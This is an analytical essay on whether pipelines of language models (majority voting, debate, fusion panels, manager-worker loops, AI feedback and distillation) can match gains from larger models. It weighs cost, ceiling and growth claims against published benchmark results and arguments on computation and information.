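# Can Language Models That Critique and Train One Another Substitute for Scale?

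## Scale, combinations of models, and what substitution would mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For years, developers improved these models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. Developers can also get more out of models by having several work on one problem, where they vote, criticise one another's answers, or grade one another during training. Whether such combinations can match the gains from greater size is partly a question of money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

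### Scale, and two kinds of computation

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights by pre-training. They feed the model a passage, compare its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. A model can learn arithmetic this way, because some ability to subtract helps it predict what follows "175 − 35 =".

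Scale is the size of one model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Empirical formulas called scaling laws relate these quantities to prediction error, and they gave developers some confidence that a larger model would be worth its cost.

A developer uses training compute once, to set the model's weights. Inference compute is used each time the model runs, and is usually counted in tokens or dollars. If training costs C and each answer costs c, then n answers cost C + nc in total. A model that is cheaper to train but needs more computation per answer is therefore cheaper overall only up to some volume of use. If a developer saves $90 million on training but each answer costs one cent more, the saving is gone after nine billion answers, or nine for each of a billion users.

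A single model can also use more computation when it answers. Reasoning systems do this by first writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from computation at the time of use and from post-training (training that follows pre-training), and less from model size alone. A fair test of a pipeline, meaning any arrangement of several model calls that feed one result, should therefore compare it with both a bigger model and a single model that reasons for longer.

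### Combining models at use

A word problem from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the arrangements easy to compare. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in total. One of two copies of the 2023 ChatGPT answered 595. The other used x for the number of rubies but wrote the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35) instead of 2x, then guessed at x and answered 225.

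The simplest pipeline is majority voting, which means asking a model the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. The attempts differ because models choose tokens partly at random. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which counts only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. Sampling 40 answers per question raised PaLM's score on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

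Majority voting favours the model's most likely answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose that every attempt gives either 595 or 225 for the chest, and that the probability of 595, the right answer, is 0.6. Three votes then produce the right answer 65% of the time, and nine votes 73%. If the probability is 0.4, three votes produce it 35% of the time, and nine votes only 27%.

Debate lets the attempts influence one another. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the basic procedure. In the first round, every model answers alone. In each later round, every model receives all the previous round's answers, including its own, and revises. A majority vote after the last round decides the final answer. In the transcript from Du and colleagues, the copy that had answered 225 read the other solution and adopted its count of 140 rubies, but still wrongly subtracted 35 from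 the emeralds and got 560. It reached 595 in round three.

On a set of school maths problems, three copies of a model debating for two rounds scored 85%, against 81% for a vote among three copies and 77% for a single copy, each with a margin of error of around four points. But debate generated at least twice as many answers as the vote, and that count understates the extra computation because every round feeds the earlier answers back in. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), an experiment with small models, debate generated about as many tokens as nine independent samples but processed 3.4 times as many in total.

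In fusion, also known as mixture-of-agents, one model reads several answers and writes a new one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the models that answer "proposers" and the model that combines their answers the "aggregator". The aggregator's instructions include a warning that some of the answers may be wrong. If two solutions give 225 and one gives 595, an aggregator can in principle spot the misplaced 35 and choose 595, whereas a majority vote would choose 225. Fusion also works on essays and reports, where voting doesn't work because no two answers are identical. Six openly available models, arranged in layers with each layer reading the previous layer's outputs, scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares answers with GPT-4's own. GPT-4o, the best single model in the comparison, scored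 57.5%.

A lead model that hands out subtasks works differently, because its helpers no longer attempt the same question. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a lead that plans the work, sends bounded pieces to subagents and assembles what they return. The chest problem suits this pattern poorly because the emerald count depends on the ruby count, so the subagent counting emeralds would have to wait for the one counting rubies. A review of new software divides much better, with one subagent checking security, another test coverage and another style. Anthropic warns that even there, details tend to get lost when every finding passes through the lead.

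Any of these pipelines can include a checker, such as a critic, which points out faults in words ("you subtracted 35 twice"), or a verifier, which scores whether an answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a verifier for a system that generates many solutions and returns the one the verifier ranks highest. If nine out of ten attempts give 225 and one gives the correct answer, 595, a good verifier still ranks 595 highest. The accuracy that this filtering adds is called the generation-verification gap.

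Some verifiers are models and make mistakes themselves. An outside check, such as running code or checking a formal proof, does not depend on any model's opinion. For the chest, a few lines of code could confirm that there are 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, that there are twice as many emeralds as rubies, and that the total is correct, but someone has to translate the words into those conditions first. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good, without specific criteria, will approve whatever it receives.

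### Combining models in training

Voting, debate and fusion don't change a model's weights, so the model remains just as likely to repeat a mistake. Training on other models' outputs or judgements does change the weights, so any gain persists and later answers need no extra model calls.

The basic tool is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. In the chest example, a program could compare the model's final answer with the stored correct answer, 595, and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it doesn't require a second model.

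AI feedback replaces the stored answer, or a human's label, with a model's judgement. A judge model compares two solutions to the chest problem and picks the one with 280 emeralds, and that choice becomes the reward. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, used a short written list of principles and AI feedback to train a relatively harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The weakness of this method is that the judge can make the same mistake as the model being trained. If the judge also misplaces the 35, training makes the wrong answer, 225, more common.

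In self-play, the models also set the tasks. For example, one copy rewrites a word problem about a chest so that it holds 210 diamonds and 60 fewer rubies, and another copy tries to solve it. The models can invent problems without limit, but new problems have no answer key, so the answers have to be checked by a program, a vote or a judge.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. The teacher writes out the solution that ends in 595, and the student learns to reproduce it token by token. The company Thinking Machines points out in *On-Policy Distillation* that the student then practises only on the sort of text the teacher writes and never learns to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores every token. An ordinary reward would give the attempt that ended in 225 a single zero, whereas the teacher's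 scores would presumably be low at "2(x − 35)", where the reasoning went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines about ice cubes in a frying pan, the teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the best models, because it requires a teacher that already has the ability being taught. That argument is strongest for a single teacher, since several teachers with different strengths might produce a student that is better overall than any of them.

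### Copies of one model, and different models

Almost every arrangement above can use several copies of one model or several different models. Copies share the same weights, so their outputs differ only by chance. Different models may have learned from different data, so one may know something another doesn't. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) call these two sources of variety in-model and cross-model diversity, and their results suggest that cross-model diversity often hurts performance more than it helps.

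Whether a mixture of models beats repeated answers from one model seems to depend mostly on which model is repeated. On AlpacaEval, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored 61.3% with six different proposers and 56.7% with six answers from one model. Li and colleagues used the same six models and got the opposite result: six answers from the strongest, WizardLM, scored 65.7%, while the mixture scored 59.1%. Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested WizardLM as the only proposer, and it scored 63.8%, above their mixture. Adding different models adds different knowledge, but it usually adds some worse answers as well.

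Variety within a team appears to help debate correct a wrong initial majority. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of the same model.

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, offers a fusion service in which a panel of models researches a question, a judge lists where they agree and conflict, and one model writes the final answer. Thomas reports scores on 100 research tasks in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% alone, 65.5% when fused with a second copy of itself, and 67.6% when fused with GPT-5.5, which scored 60.0% alone. As a rough division, 6.7 of the 8.8 points gained came from fusing Opus with itself, and the other 2.1 came from replacing the second copy with GPT-5.5.

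### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who say that combining models can substitute for scale may mean any of three things, and support for one is easily mistaken for support for another.

(a) The cost claim is that a pipeline of smaller models matches a bigger model at equal or lower total cost. A pipeline that was as accurate as the bigger model on the same tasks would support this claim if its total cost, including training and every call, were no higher. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which well-allocated inference compute let a small model outperform one 14 times larger. That supports substituting inference compute for size, but the result used only one small model, not a combination. Thomas reports a result closer to the claim, in which a panel of three cheap models scored 64.7%, against 65.3% for Claude Fable 5,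 at half the cost. But Opus 4.8, which is not a cheap model, wrote the panel's final answers, and a price per query does not fully account for training costs. If developers distilled the small models from a large one, the total should also include the cost of training the large one.

(b) *The ceiling claim is that a pipeline of the best models exceeds every single model at any price.* Cost is irrelevant to this claim. A pipeline would support it by beating the best single model even after that model has had as much computation as it can use. Fable 5 fused with GPT-5.5 scored 69.0% in the same test, 3.7 points above Fable 5 alone. Thomas gives no score for Fable 5 fused with itself, but Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when fused with itself, so doing the same with Fable 5 might have closed the gap.

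(c) *The growth claim is that the gains continue round after round, as gains from scale have.* Supporting it would require training models on a pipeline's outputs, building the next pipeline from the improved models, and repeating this many times without the gains levelling off on tests that the loop does not grade. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of self-improvement, which is that the loop runs without continuing human correction and each round builds on the last. Such evidence is scarce. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed, external standard. A one-off jump from voting does not bear on the growth claim, because more votes only bring the result closer to the answer the model already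 favoured.

### Three views

One view is that combining models can replace scale because a group of modest models can pool their different strengths, as the open models did when they outscored GPT-4o.

Sceptics reply that the gains come merely from extra computation. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate beat a single answer by 6.6 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent samples. In *PACE* (2026), debate scored 56.7% on the harder MMLU-Pro with about 19,600 tokens, while voting scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The difference in accuracy is within the noise.

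Another view is that combination multiplies the benefit of scale, so the same arrangement helps a better model more. Voting raised PaLM's score on school maths by 17.9 points, but it raised the score of UL2, a model with 20 billion weights, by only 3.2 points, from 4.1% to 7.3%.

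## The view that combined models can replace scale

People who hold this view expect combining models to bring the gains that have so far come from making them larger. Andrew Trask, who once worked on language models at DeepMind, stated it most boldly in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* (June 2026): "No single frontier AI system will ever achieve the capability frontier ever again." The capability frontier is the best performance available from anyone. Trask compares today's large AI developers with the mainframe makers of the 1960s. Once telephone lines linked the mainframes, the network could do more than any machine on it, and a company that built a stronger mainframe only made the network stronger.

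### Early results, 2023 and 2024

The research behind this view began soon after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, Du and colleagues had copies of a model debate their answers. Debate's largest gain over voting came in arithmetic, on expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. One copy of the model got 67% right, a vote among three copies 69%, and a debate among three copies 82%. The copies were correcting errors that voting left in place. In some debates every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote can't do. In other debates the copies settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

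Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, used more votes and no discussion between models. They asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each school maths question 40 times. Voting raised the accuracy of the version with 13 billion weights from 35% to 59%, while the version with 70 billion weights scored 54% with a single answer. This is a direct case of substitution, since the smaller model outscored one about five times its size.

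Voting took a lot of computation, though. A model's computation per token grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so 40 answers from the small model take about seven times as much computation as one answer of similar length from the large one. Voting also helped the large model, which reached 74% with 40 votes. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, 40 votes raised the small model's score from 42% to 51%, still below the large model's 55% with a single answer.

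In their work on mixture-of-agents, also from 2024, Wang and colleagues found that a model tends to write a better answer when given other models' answers, even when those are worse than what it would have written alone. They called this "collaborativeness". The best open model in their team scored 51.3% by itself on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 65.1% for the team. When they had the aggregator pick the best of the proposed answers instead of writing a new one, it did much worse, so it had apparently been combining material from several answers. A smaller version of the team cost less to run than GPT-4o and still beat it by 1.8 points. The lead did not carry over to MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also grades, where the full team scored 9.25 out of 10 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 9.31.

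### OpenRouter's Fusion

OpenRouter turned the idea into a product, the Fusion service, in 2026. As Thomas describes it, the models on the panel work at the same time, and each can search the web and open pages. The judge lists the models' agreements and conflicts, what only one model found, and what they all missed. The writer composes the answer from that analysis. The process often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary call.

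The headline scores come from *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks from the search company Perplexity. Its researchers started with 1,000 requests from users of Perplexity's research product, choosing ones where the user seemed unhappy with an answer. They had a language model remove personal details and make the requests more demanding, then filtered them. One task is to find out who designed three treehouses shown at Longwood Gardens in 2008, and to find a source from that time describing how the designers built them.

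Each task has its own marking scheme, which experts such as doctors, lawyers and financial analysts helped to write. A scheme contains 39 criteria on average, and about half of them are facts that the report must get right. A judge model decides which criteria the report meets. The score is the sum of the weights of those criteria, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Some criteria describe errors and have negative weights. Dangerous medical advice can subtract 500 points, while a correct fact adds at most 20.

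This way of scoring suits fusion. If two reports each meet 24 of 40 equally weighted criteria, and 18 of those are the same, each report scores 60%. A writer that keeps everything correct from both meets 30 criteria and scores 75%. In the treehouse task, one panel member might find the designer and another the old article, and the writer only has to recognize that it has both.

These are the scores that Thomas published in June. Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel.

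| Models | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 + GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8 + Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Kimi K2.6 + DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 45.4% |
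| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 43.1% |

The top row is relevant to the ceiling claim, and the panel of three cheap models, which costs about half as much as Fable 5, is relevant to the cost claim.

OpenRouter sells this service, and it both chose and ran the test, but it was fairly open about the problems. During testing, the models' web searches turned up the DRACO marking scheme, so OpenRouter excluded those pages before producing the published scores. Fable 5's content filters also blocked seven of the 100 tasks, so its score is an average over the other 93. If it would have averaged less than about 57% on the missing seven, its score over all 100 would have fallen below the cheap panel's 64.7%.

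The cheap panel also had an expensive writer, Opus. In an earlier version of *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash, one of the cheap models, did the writing instead. This all-cheap panel scored 63.8%, more than any single model in the May test, which did not include Fable 5, so the panel doesn't seem to need Opus. However, something probably lowered two of the single-model scores in May. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 40.6% alone in May and 60.3% in June, and Kimi K2.6 went from 27.3% to 53.7%, while the other models in both tests moved by less than two points. The all-cheap panel's lead over its best member is 3.5 points if DeepSeek's June score is used, compared with 22 points if only the May scores are used.

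Trask expected scores to keep climbing as OpenRouter added models. In May, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed the overall score (65.9% against 66.0%), because gains on academic and medical questions offset losses on general knowledge and law. In June, adding it to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 raised the score by 0.7 points. *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion*, an attempt to reproduce and extend OpenRouter's result, reports 70.6% for a panel of five models, again with Opus 4.8 as the writer, which is 1.6 points above OpenRouter's best pair.

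A bigger worry is that the single models may not have had a fair chance. Every model had a fixed budget of tool calls, such as searches, and Thomas suspects that Opus 4.8 would have done better with more. If the limit applied to each panel member separately, a panel of two could search twice as much as a model working alone. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard, lists 80.4% for Opus 4.8 alone in Anthropic's own test, which allowed about a million tokens per task. That is 21.6 points above OpenRouter's figure, but Anthropic also used a different judge model, and changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points, so it is unclear how much of the gap, if any, came from the budget. In the original *DRACO* tests, Perplexity's research product, built on Opus 4.6, scored 70.5%, while Opus 4.6 with search and code tools scored 59.8%. Perplexity was grading its own product, but the gap is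 about as large as Fusion's gains, and it came from better organisation around the same model.

DRACO has no long tasks either, and Thomas says that Fable 5 does best on those. *Model Fusion*, from LiteLLM, a company whose software routes requests to different models, describes a small test that went somewhat beyond research reports. An agent carried out 21 tasks on a computer's command line, such as cracking a password hash. Fable 5 fused with Opus 5 and Kimi K3 solved 14 of them, and Fable 5 alone solved 9. The fused version solved six tasks that Fable 5 alone did not, and the reverse happened once. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight, and LiteLLM ran each arrangement only once. Fable 5's share of the fused run cost $70.37, more than the $67.13 for the entire single-model run, so fusion added to the big model's work and did not replace it.

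### Qwen3.8-27B and the shared folder

The strongest result for small models came in August 2026 and used only one model. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. The model scored 66.8% in a single call and 92.4% when it acted as a manager and a series of workers. Fable 5 scored 90.4% in a single call.

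Some accounts of this experiment have five small models beating a giant. Blanco (2026), in *¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?*, for example, writes of five coordinated instances. The number appears in the method's nickname, "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans", but the method has no team of five. It is a loop of calls to the same model, each of which starts with no memory of the others and learns what has happened only from files in a shared folder:

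1. A manager call reads the problem, writes a short strategy and lists three to six tasks.
2. A worker call notes the main difficulty, some possible approaches and the likely pitfalls. It doesn't write a solution yet.
3. The manager merges all this into one task list and names the next task.
4. A fresh worker, which sees the plan, the notes, the current program and its one task, carries out the task and rewrites the program and the notes.
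5. Ordinary software runs the program on the problem's public sample tests and reports the first failure to the manager. If a test fails, the manager can't declare the problem solved.

The last three steps repeat up to ten times. All the calls use the same weights, so the team has no knowledge that the single model lacks. Gao and colleagues credit the gain to splitting problems up and writing ideas down before coding, so that later calls can build on them. Short calls also keep the model from writing at excessive length. Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit of 128,000 tokens in 150 of its 500 single-call attempts, and in one attempt with a higher limit it repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. The token limit explains only a little of the difference, though, because nearly doubling it raised the single-call score by 3.2 points.

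The two-point lead over Fable 5 is well within the noise, and it depends on how the answers are graded. LiveCodeBench's own grader put Fable 5 ahead, with 87.4% to the Qwen loop's 84.4%. Gao and colleagues found that this grader failed some correct programs because it kept feeding them the first line of input, and that it accepted only one answer to each of four problems that have several. Fixing both faults added 8 points to the loop's score and 3 to Fable 5's. Both corrections look right to me.

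The comparison was also uneven because, for 73 of the 100 problems, the loop could run its program on sample tests and try again, while Fable 5 had one call and no tests. The researchers never gave Fable 5 the same manager, because of the expense. Opus 5 rose from 88% to 95% in a single run with an earlier version of the manager, so Fable 5 might well have improved too.

One run through all 100 problems cost $61.11 with Fable 5 and $47.82 with the Qwen3.8-27B loop, a modest saving. The view's best case on price is a sibling model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which scored 93.0% in the same loop for $5.76. It has 125 billion weights but uses only 6 billion of them for each token. These prices are for using the models and don't show who paid to train them.

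Blanco also reports an independent reproduction by a software project called memdoor, which ran the first ten problems five times each. On average, the original loop solved 9.6 of the ten, memdoor's own version solved 9.8, and a single call to Fable 5 solved 8.0. The difference is in the same direction as the paper's, but each of the ten problems accounts for ten percentage points of the score.

### The premises

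The idea behind these results is that a pool of models contains knowledge that none of its members has. A problem from Du and colleagues shows how this can happen. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of it, her computer restarts for 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. ChatGPT counted the 40 minutes before the restart but then added time for only the remaining 120 GB, and answered 120 minutes. Google's Bard worked out that the full file takes 100 minutes but left out the time already lost, so its answer was also wrong. After reading Bard's attempt, ChatGPT combined the correct parts of both attempts and got the right answer, 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. Of 20 such problems, Bard solved 11, ChatGPT 14, and the pair in debate 17.

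The aggregator still has to recognise which pieces are right, and a model that supplies good material may be poor at this. In the mixture-of-agents tests by Wang and colleagues, WizardLM was the best proposer of six models, but the team scored 52.9% with WizardLM as its aggregator, against 61.3% with Qwen1.5-110B. Opus 4.8 also gained so much from a second copy of itself that differences in the models' knowledge explain less of Fusion's success than one might expect. The two copies may have found different web pages, however.

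Supporters can answer that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly check 83 × 97. If this holds generally, a group of modest models can produce many attempts and keep the good ones. It holds well for programs, which presumably is partly why the Qwen loop did so well. It holds much less well for research reports, because checking whether a source supports a claim can take as long as finding the source. Models also reject good ideas. In one problem Gao and colleagues describe, an earlier Qwen model found the right shortcut while planning, dismissed it as too error-prone and chose a slower method, which a worker then coded with a bug. The same model had solved the problem in a single call.

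The most ambitious argument for replacing scale comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go partly from records of human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. If self-play can produce a program better than one trained on human games, perhaps language models can improve one another without more human text or a larger model.

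The analogy with Go is less encouraging for two reasons. The rules of Go decide who won, so every game ends with a perfectly reliable reward, but no comparable rules establish whether an essay or a business plan is good. AlphaGo Zero was also a single network that trained on millions of games against itself. This self-play replaced human examples but required a great deal of training compute, which is part of scale. Experiments are needed to show whether similar loops work for language models.

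Trask mainly argues that different models make different mistakes, which cancel when their outputs are combined. According to Trask, combining models once won machine-learning accuracy contests so reliably that conferences banned it. If the mistakes are independent, three models that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single model.

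Trask also argues that a combination pools the data, computation and talent that went into all its members, so scaling laws favour it over any one of them. But scaling laws describe how one model's performance changes when developers train it with more data and computation. Models that exchange finished answers haven't learned from each other's data, and the laws don't predict how well they will perform together.

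The remaining argument is the mainframe argument, that the network absorbs every stronger model. This may be true of the best achievable performance, since a well-designed combination can include any better model that someone releases. But the network then depends on scale. Trask's recipe begins with "any frontier AI model" and adds a cheaper rival and a leading open model, and somebody has to train all three. Trask notes that users of open models pay only to run them, because the training is free to them. That lasts only as long as developers are willing to give it away. A reader commented that the large developers could also forbid customers to combine their models with others, and doubted that open models would keep up if those developers stopped competitors from distilling their models as well.

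## The view that the gains are extra computation

Sceptics accept that a pipeline usually beats one call to the model inside it, but they argue that a pipeline makes many calls and should be compared with a single model given as much computation. If the pipeline does no better than that, the exchange between models has added nothing, and a developer could get the same improvement more simply. OpenRouter's figures give this view some support, since most of Opus 4.8's gain came from pairing it with a second copy of itself.

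*PACE*, which appeared in November 2026, divides a pipeline's gain over a single answer into two parts. The first is what the model would have gained by using the same computation without any exchange, for instance for more votes. The remainder, which can be negative, is the contribution of models reading one another's work. In the paper's experiment on MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, got 40.8% of the questions right in one pass, 56.7% with debate and 58.1% with voting. The extra computation can therefore account for all of debate's 16-point gain.

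### What a debate costs

To set up a fair vote, one has to know how many independent samples a debate could have paid for. *PACE* gives a formula. Suppose that a prompt is c tokens long and an answer is a tokens long, so that one sample costs c + a. K models that debate for T rounds make KT calls, each at least that expensive. In every round after the first, each model also reads the K − 1 answers that the others have just written, which adds the reading of (T − 1)K(K − 1) answers in total. Dividing everything by the cost of one sample gives

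KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of a sample's tokens, a/(c + a). With a 100-token prompt and a 400-token answer, r is 0.8. Three models debating for two rounds then make six calls and read six answers, which costs 6 + 6 × 0.8 = 10.8 samples. Du and colleagues compared a debate of this shape with a vote among three copies, when a vote among about eleven would have been a fairer match.

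The compute required grows quickly. Five models debating for three rounds use the equivalent of 15 + 40r samples, or 47 if r is 0.8. If the models reread every earlier round instead of only the last, compute grows with the square of the number of rounds. The formula is only a guide. When *PACE* measured a debate among five models over three rounds, it used about as many tokens as 22 samples.

The formula also counts a token that a model reads the same as one it writes. This puts debate at a disadvantage, because reading is faster and providers charge less for it. If only written tokens count, the three-model debate is equivalent to six samples rather than 10.8.

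### The argument from information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single model has an advantage in principle. Their argument has four steps:

1. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single model has in front of it (the question, any documents and its reasoning so far), and M the messages that the members of a team pass to one another.
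2. The team writes its messages from C, so M can depend on Y only through C.
3. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that processing cannot create information. In symbols, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
4. The lowest possible error rate for someone who sees C is therefore no higher than for someone who sees only M. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and then apply the same rule to them as the team does, and would be wrong exactly as often. They might also find a better rule.

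The chest of gems problem shows how a team can lose information. One agent works out that there are 140 rubies and passes that number on, but leaves out that there are twice as many emeralds as rubies. An agent that sees only the message can't work out the total, whereas a single model can still refer to the whole problem.

The argument is valid, but it concerns the best possible use of C, and real models overlook things, especially in long or confusing contexts. Messages written from the full context could therefore still be more useful than the part of it that a single model manages to take in. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this and tested it by damaging the context for Qwen3-30B, an open model. They found that a team working in sequence can beat a single model, but only when most of the context is corrupted. The single model was ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones,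 and the team was clearly ahead at 70%. Masking tokens gave a similar result, but when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single model kept its lead even at the highest level of damage.

The theorem is also about information, but models are often limited by computation. The number 8,051 contains all the information needed to find its factors, but finding them still takes work. By the same theorem, a chain of thought contains no information about the answer that the question lacked, yet writing one out makes models more accurate. *PACE* states this limit of the theorem explicitly. If every agent receives the same prompt, the transcript of their debate adds no information to it, but this does not show whether debate or voting makes better use of a given number of tokens. In most debates, every agent also keeps the original question, so no information is lost either.

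Step 2 fails altogether if the agents know different things. An agent can write messages that do not depend on C alone if it has read another document, as could happen in DRACO's treehouse task, or if it is a model with different weights. The theorem then gives the single model no advantage.

But a team can fail even when its members together have all the information they need. *PACE* tested this with a puzzle in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates. Each copy saw the same four criteria plus two of six others. A wrong candidate led by six points on the criteria any one copy could see, but the right one won by 38 to 32 on all ten. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, while a vote with about the same number of tokens found it only 1% of the time. That difference doesn't show that the copies learned from one another, because a placebo debate,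 in which each copy received messages about other puzzles instead of its peers' messages, scored 24.8%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, and a single call that saw all ten criteria scored 92.5%. The copies mentioned all of their private information in only 6% of the puzzles. The paper also cites Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), who found a similar gap across 15 models. Groups with divided information scored 30.1%, and a single model with all of it scored 80.7%.

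### One model against five kinds of team

The theorem can't settle the question, so the case depends on experiments. Tran and Kiela tested four models from three families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5) on questions from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. The questions require a chain of facts, such as finding a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. From MuSiQue, they used only questions with four steps.

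They gave the single model and the teams the same limit on thinking tokens, meaning the tokens of intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. They tried five kinds of team. A sequential team plans the steps and works through them in order. A subtask team works on separate parts at the same time. A team with roles has two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate, two models answer and criticise each other. In the ensemble, several models answer and a judge picks one answer. These are the average scores over all the models and both sets of questions:

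| Thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
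| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single model has the highest average from 500 tokens upward. It leads debate by three points at 1,000 tokens, but at 10,000 tokens three of the five teams are within a point of it. The paper's title uses the word "outperform", but "match" describes these results better. The single model gains almost nothing after 2,000 tokens, while several teams catch up. This suggests that most arrangements reach the same level and the single model gets there with fewer tokens.

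With a limit of 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat the single model, debate by eight points. Tran and Kiela set this result aside because no system can produce useful reasoning in so little space. Another reason to set it aside may be that the limit doesn't cover everything a model writes, so the members of a team may be able to reason in their messages to one another. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sequential team scored 65.4% on FRAMES at 100 tokens and only 69.1% at 10,000, so the limit can hardly have held it back.

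Models didn't have to use the full limit. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 thinking tokens when it worked alone and about 530 as a sequential team, but the team scored lower, 28.7% against 33.1%. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model got right, the team had found the right answer in its reasoning but lost it before the end. The information argument predicts this kind of loss, although the single model sometimes lost answers too.

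Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test, fits the pattern less well. On MuSiQue, its debates beat its single answers by three to five points at every token limit from 500 up. When Tran and Kiela told the single model to analyse the question's ambiguities before answering, the lead shrank to three points or less. Debate's advantage probably came partly from getting Gemini to think more.

### Debate against voting

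Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made a simpler comparison, between a debate among five copies of a model and a vote on the answers those copies gave in the first round, before any discussion. The debate includes all of the vote's computation and adds more, so if it doesn't beat the vote, the discussion didn't help. They ran two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven tests ranging from arithmetic to medical questions.

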